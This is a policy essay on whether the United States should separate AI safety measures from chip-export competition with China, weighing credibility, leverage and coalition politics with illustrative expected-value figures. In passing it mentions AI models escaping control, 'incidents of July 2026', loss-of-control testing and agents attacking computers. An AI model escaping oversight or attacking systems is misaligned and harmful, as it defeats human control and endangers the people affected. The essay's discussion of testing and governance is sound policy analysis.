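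The first four dialogues took place in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, so no Chinese scientist needed an American visa to attend, which avoided the most direct harm that restrictions do to contact. Meeting outside America can't remove suspicion, yet the Chinese participants came and signed. They are a small, self-selected group, since a scientist who thought American warnings were a trick would presumably have declined the invitation. The dialogues therefore show that suspicion does not stop all serious Chinese scientists from agreeing with Americans, but not how many it does stop.

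The Singapore Consensus is a harder test because it was negotiated during a trade dispute. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the United States, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. That month Washington had stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, and the two countries had put tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods. The participants still agreed on a list covering how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and keep control of them after release. They also identified topics where even competitors would gain from sharing results, such as ways of verifying what an AI system is doing. Governments did not have to adopt the list, which made it easier to sign.

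China has also taken part in the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Bengio leads the writing, and governments nominate members of the panel that advises him. China nominated Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the first full edition in January 2025. China also supported the second edition in February 2026, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to. Withdrawing from a joint scientific assessment of AI risk gave Washington weaker grounds for saying that Beijing did not take the risks seriously.

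Chinese companies have more to lose than scientists do. In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the 16 companies that first signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and not to release models whose risks they could not control. Eight months later BIS put Zhipu on its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, saying it had helped modernise China's military. The House committee devotes an annex of its November report to Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyber force, so the American reason was not obviously invented. Other Chinese companies could still conclude that signing safety commitments alongside American companies earns no goodwill in Washington.

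## Is this a reason to keep safety measures and competitive measures apart?

If competition over chips makes Chinese officials and companies warier of American safety proposals, Washington could try to separate its safety measures from its competitive ones. It could keep restricting chips to stay ahead, but stop presenting the restrictions as AI safety and drop anything from its safety proposals that mainly helps American companies.

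### The argument from consequences

Someone who judges policies by their results could argue as follows:

1. An agreement between the United States and China to limit dangerous AI would prevent serious harm. (Empirical)
2. Beijing is less likely to make such an agreement if it believes that American safety claims serve competitive ends. (Empirical)
3. Washington strengthens that belief by mixing safety measures with competitive ones, and would weaken it by keeping them apart. (Empirical)
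4. The expected benefit of separation is greater than its cost. (Empirical, apart from how much weight to give each kind of loss)
5. Governments should choose the policy with the better expected consequences. (Moral)

Washington should therefore keep safety measures and competitive measures apart.

Premise 3 claims that mixing safety measures with competitive ones feeds suspicion, and that separating them would remove it. The first claim may be true even if the second is false. A government can lose a reputation for honesty much faster than it regains one, so separation could come too late to remove the suspicion.

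Premise 4 depends partly on whose losses count. An American official may count any loss of the American lead as a harm. Someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight would count it only if it made the world worse. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it would. He fears that AI could make autocratic repression permanent, so he thinks it is vital that the most powerful countries are democracies.

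The argument does not show that restrictions with mixed motives are wrong in themselves. Governments often have several reasons for a law, and a rule that protects people from a real danger doesn't become wrong because it also helps domestic companies. Lying about the reasons may be wrong in itself, but a government could avoid that by stating them openly.

The argument from consequences applies even if every American reason is sincere, as long as Beijing believes otherwise. It gives no reason to avoid a pretext that nobody will discover, though officials should doubt that they can keep such a secret. American intelligence services used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop, and kept this hidden for only a few years.

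### When would separation be worth its cost?

The argument comes down to a simple test. Washington should separate the two kinds of measure if

rise in the chance of an agreement × value of the agreement > cost of separating

Suppose an agreement is worth 100, and keeping safety and competitive measures apart has a downside of 3 on the same scale. If separating them raises the chance of an agreement from 10% to 15%, the expected gain is 5, and Washington should do it. If the chance rises only from 10% to 11%, the expected gain is 1, and Washington should not. The figures in this section are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real values, and we could not tell from a few summits whether the chance had risen by one point or five.

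Separating safety measures from competitive ones is easier to justify when the agreement is worth more. If the agreement is worth 1,000, raising its probability by 0.3 percentage points is enough to offset a loss of 3 from separation. But a greater danger from AI may not justify almost any reassurance, because it may increase that loss as well as the agreement's value. If an American lead helps prevent a catastrophe by giving companies time for safety work, losing part of the lead does more harm when the catastrophe would be worse.

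The benefit of separating safety measures from competitive ones depends on how likely separation is to remove Beijing's suspicion and how much more willing Beijing would then be to agree. Suppose Beijing would be 15 percentage points more likely to agree without the suspicion. If separation has a 30% chance of removing it, the chance of an agreement rises by an expected 4.5 points, which justifies separation if its drawbacks are equivalent to a loss of 3 points. If separation has only a 10% chance of removing it, the expected rise is 1.5 points and separation isn't worthwhile. Even strong evidence that suspicion does harm would not show that the measures should be separated, because separation might do little to remove the suspicion.

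### What Washington would do differently

Washington could separate safety from competition in its stated reasons for measures, in the legal instruments it uses or in its bargaining positions. Each option would require different changes and have different drawbacks.

To separate its stated reasons, Washington would say what each measure was for and would not justify safety measures on competitive grounds, or the reverse. The Commerce Department would not present a test of a Chinese model's safeguards as proof that America was winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would not promise continued chip restrictions in the interview where he announced an understanding on military AI. This would need no new law and little effort. But it can't require people to hide a connection they see between safety and competition. Amodei thinks chip restrictions give American companies time for safety, so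 he would mislead his readers if he called them purely competitive. He could still say which of his proposals depended on that connection and which, like outside evaluators, did not.

To separate safety measures from competitive ones, Washington would use different laws, agencies and lists for each. In the summer of 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, it instead used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, taking them off the market for weeks. Export controls mainly restrict foreigners' access, but a dangerous model can also do harm when Americans use it. A testing law that covered every powerful model sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based, would address the danger more directly. Washington could also move CAISI, which tests models, out of the department that writes the chip rules.

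Changing the legal basis of the chip rules would be harder. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science and technology, so officials can lawfully call a competitive measure a security measure. Congress would have to give openly competitive restrictions their own legal basis, and it has little reason to do that while the present law works.

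To keep safety and competition apart in negotiations, Washington would neither offer chips in return for safety commitments nor threaten to withhold them. The Center for American Progress came close to recommending this in September, when it urged both sides not to spend the AI dialogue on distillation and export controls. Officials other than the tariff negotiators could run the dialogue, and both governments could promise to continue it if the trade truce lapses in January. But Beijing might not welcome this. Its own proposals for governing AI include equal access to the technology, so it could see taking chips off the agenda as a way to protect the restrictions from negotiation.

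Washington can apply the test to each kind of separation. In this example an agreement is again worth 100.

| What Washington separates | Rise in the chance of an agreement | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | 1 point | 1 | 0.5 |
| Legal instruments | 2 points | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bargaining | 1 point | 1 | 2 |

Given these figures, Washington should separate its reasons and its legal instruments but keep linking chips and safety in negotiations. Separating everything would gain 4 and lose 4, which is no better than separating nothing. However, the effects may depend on each other. For example, Beijing might ignore new stated reasons unless a change in the law supported them.

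### Why officials keep invoking safety

Keeping safety measures apart from competitive ones could benefit the United States as a whole but disadvantage each official who has to do it. An official who calls a measure a matter of safety or security meets less resistance. Congress has exempted export rules from the usual requirement to invite public comment, and legislators are reluctant to vote against anything that protects the country. If the claim turns out to be doubtful, the harm falls on later negotiators, perhaps under another president, whose warnings Beijing no longer believes.

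Economists call this a commons problem, after the shared pasture where each herder gains by adding a cow but all of them suffer from the overgrazing. Suppose a future agreement is worth 100 to the country, and each doubtful appeal to safety lowers the chance of reaching it by 0.2 percentage points. The country then loses 0.2 each time. If the appeal is worth 0.1 to the department that makes it, and the department bears only a tenth of the country's loss, or 0.02, it goes ahead. After 20 such appeals, the departments have gained 2 in total and the country has lost 4.

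One department cannot solve this by being careful, because the others will keep using safety as a pretext for competitive measures. Each new pretext also does less damage when the government has little credibility left to lose, so officials have the least reason for restraint when credibility most needs repair. The president or Congress would have to impose a common rule, such as requiring every department to state which danger a safety measure reduces and what evidence would lead it to withdraw the measure.

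Companies can also make safety warnings less credible. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The US administration was about to allow the sales in return for 25% of the proceeds. No government would license a nuclear weapon on those terms, so a Chinese official could conclude either that Amodei was exaggerating or that Washington was reckless. If he thought Amodei was exaggerating, he would have reason to discount Anthropic's next warning, even one about a model that really had escaped control. That could harm others as well as Anthropic.

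### Would separation give up time and leverage?

Amodei would reply to the case for separation that restrictions on chips make safety possible. He made this argument well before his September essay, in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He said that a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time to be careful, or by holding back its rival with export controls, which widens the gap without that drawback. He also argued that one law can bind all American companies, but no law binds both the United States and China.

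This is a good reason to keep the restrictions, but Washington can keep them and still separate them from safety measures. It could say openly that the chip rules exist to preserve a lead, and that it values the lead partly for the time it provides. That claim would be easier to believe if companies had to use the time. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after the incidents of July 2026, but they had largely restarted by early September, and neither had adopted a formal pause. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would go further by setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

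A lead in AI could bring leverage as well as time. In the favourable scenario of its paper on 2028, Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Amodei explained how this might work in a late 2024 essay quoted by The Cairo Review. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually even the adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain.

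Restrictions give Washington leverage only if it is willing to lift them, because otherwise Beijing gains nothing by agreeing to a safety measure. But lifting them shrinks the American lead and the time that lead provides. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety and also keep the export controls, so his plan provides time but offers China little in return. Washington could try to use the lead for time at first and ease the restrictions once a verified agreement had slowed both countries, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would follow through. If Beijing suspects that safety is a pretext, it will expect Washington to find a new reason to keep the restrictions, so the suspicion weakens Washington's leverage as well as its safety warnings.

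The terms of Amodei's coalition also make it a poor offer to Beijing. He would admit countries that are not natural allies if they met its standards, but those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards for civil liberties. The Chinese Communist Party might accept a limit on dangerous models in return for chips, but it is unlikely to change how it governs to get them. Amodei sets these conditions because he counts repression among the dangers of AI, but they mean the restrictions would do little to win Beijing's agreement to a narrower safety measure.

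In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This would link trade and safety openly, without a pretext, so Beijing would know what Washington wanted and why it was applying pressure. But a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat afterwards, so the agreement would need stronger verification than one that both sides wanted.

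Washington's leverage may also be weaker than these plans assume. Anthropic cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of obtaining restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Yet Beijing kept most of the H200s out of the mainland, so the officials who would negotiate an agreement want the chips less than the companies do. Beijing can also apply pressure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV in *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Washington "has to tread carefully" because China can restrict exports of rare earths. The United States needs these metals for missiles and drones.

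It is also not certain that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls this a significant assumption that needs more research. He cites Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race in which teams know their own progress but not their rivals'. In the model, adding teams makes the outcome worse at low levels of capability but better at higher levels. The model concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of a lead, so it casts only indirect doubt on Anthropic's claim.

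Ding also argues that AI may take a decade or more to change national power, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In that case, China would have time to build its own chip industry, as the restrictions encourage it to do, and the American lead and leverage would fade before they mattered most. Ding's objection is much weaker if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects.

The test can count leverage as an effect on the chance of an agreement. If reassurance would raise that chance by five points but the loss of leverage would lower it by four, separating the measures gains only one point, which is too little to outweigh a cost of 3. But arguing for leverage can also increase suspicion in Beijing. *Targeting China's AI*, a Global Times editorial against Amodei's essay, attacked the leverage part of his plan.

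### Chips serve both purposes

Washington cannot keep the measures apart by applying them to different things, because safety agreements and competitive restrictions both depend on chips. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as a contested basis for verifying AI development because some countries already enforce export controls on the hardware. Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

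Washington can still separate safety rules from competitive ones by what they require. A safety rule would limit models or clusters according to what they can do, and would apply to American data centres too, whereas a competitive rule names China and tightens as China advances. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement, which includes such a safety rule, would give up the American technological lead in AI. Few American officials would accept that loss, but it would easily convince Beijing that the rule was not meant to keep America ahead.

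Governments are more likely to have safety rules and competitive rules at once, which would make separation incomplete. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments come to rely on checks built into chips. He accepts that the controls may be worth it anyway but wants their supporters to acknowledge the drawback. If he is right, separation would raise the chance of an agreement less than it would if the two kinds of rule covered different things.

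### Do mixed reasons hold American support together?

In the 2025 interview, Amodei described as "absolutely correct" the common argument against American AI laws that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down. Chip restrictions give legislators an answer to that argument, so some may vote for safety rules they would otherwise oppose. In June he wrote that testing models before release and restricting chips both have a common-sense appeal across the political spectrum. If he is right, a politician who mentions both will attract more support than one who keeps them apart.

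Losing that support could do substantial harm. Suppose a law requiring tests of American models is worth 20 on the scale used above, and separation cuts its chance of passing from 50% to 40%. The expected loss is 2, which is most of the loss of 3 assumed earlier.

But politicians can build a coalition without giving the same reasons for every measure. One group can vote for chip restrictions in return for another group's votes for testing. Some safety laws have also passed without any measure against China. An Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced AI models from January 2028, and the state legislature could not have offered export controls in exchange because it has no power over exports. Anthropic supported that law and similar ones in California and New York. But Democrats control all three legislatures, so these laws don't show what could pass a divided Congress.

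A coalition that supports safety as a way to beat China may also oppose an agreement with China. Falcucci, who criticised Amodei's essay in the *Straits Times*, cited a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to work with them against common threats. Politicians who present testing as part of the contest with Beijing could therefore win the vote on testing but make a later treaty harder to ratify. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety American rules can provide without Chinese ones.

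### What would make separation believable?

A government that used safety as a cover for competition would also announce that it kept the two apart, so Beijing would learn little from the announcement alone. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the CCTV-linked post that set out conditions for the September talks said that all parties must jointly draw the line between threats and competition. It also accused Washington of trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into global rules. Beijing would probably see a line drawn only by Americans as another such attempt.

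Washington could show that it meant to keep safety measures and competitive measures apart by dropping a restriction that has competitive value but no safety value. Suppose Beijing is 30% confident that Washington is sincere, and believes that a sincere government would drop such a restriction half the time and an insincere one a tenth of the time. Dropping it should then raise Beijing's confidence to 68%. If the restriction matters so little that an insincere government would drop it 40% of the time, confidence should rise only to 35%, so Washington has to give up some of its advantage to be persuasive.

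Finding a suitable restriction to drop is difficult. Paul Triolo suggests in The Cairo Review that easing controls on inference chips would build confidence. But these chips also run AI agents, including ones that attack other people's computers, so controlling them has some safety value. The 2022 limit on equipment for making flash memory, which also goes into phones and laptops, is a better candidate. Washington would also have to drop the restriction without taking a share of the sales, unlike with the H20 and H200, or the decision would look commercial.

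Washington could also bind American companies by the rules it proposes to others, the other condition in the CCTV-linked post. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met it. But the administration keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot check what it requires or whether it favours anyone. Publishing the framework would be an easy first step. In June, Amodei proposed a stronger one, a law under which independent testers would assess powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. If the law applied to Chinese models on the same terms, officials in Beijing could confirm that by reading it.

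A country's restrictions on its own companies are persuasive only if those companies lose something by them. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. That may reassure Americans, but it also shows Beijing that the restraint would leave its rival's position intact. It would be more persuasive if a company held back a finished model while a Chinese competitor released a similar one.

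Washington could also share safety research. The Center for American Progress recommends publishing new methods for controlling AI, and says the United States might benefit even if China did not reciprocate, because safer Chinese models would also reduce the danger to Americans. It also wants American officials to brief the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. The United States would give up little competitive advantage by doing either, so both steps are weak evidence of good faith. They would still be useful, because Chinese engineers could test the methods and the account of the attack for themselves.

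Stating mixed motives openly would be simpler than any of these steps, and some Americans already do it. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that export controls are meant to keep democratic countries at the forefront of AI. Officials have more reason to avoid doing so. China complained about the chip controls to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and admitting that the controls also had a commercial purpose would weaken an American defence based on national security. Japan and the Netherlands, which joined the controls reluctantly, would also find it harder to defend them at home.

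Openness about competitive aims would not make Beijing friendlier. In June 2026, after Anthropic had set out its aims at length, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* still accused the company of advising Washington on how to contain Chinese AI, and noted that it had been recruiting geopolitical analysts. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei makes an arms race more likely by emphasising hostility towards China. On this view, stating the rivalry openly does as much harm as disguising it.

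The harm may depend on what Washington is asking Beijing to do. Admitting its competitive aims, as Washington did with the Cold War embargo, would do little to help it negotiate a shared limit on the pace of AI development, and might make that harder by confirming Beijing's fear of being cheated. But the admission would give Chinese officials less reason to suspect a hidden aim when a warning arrived over the incident channel.
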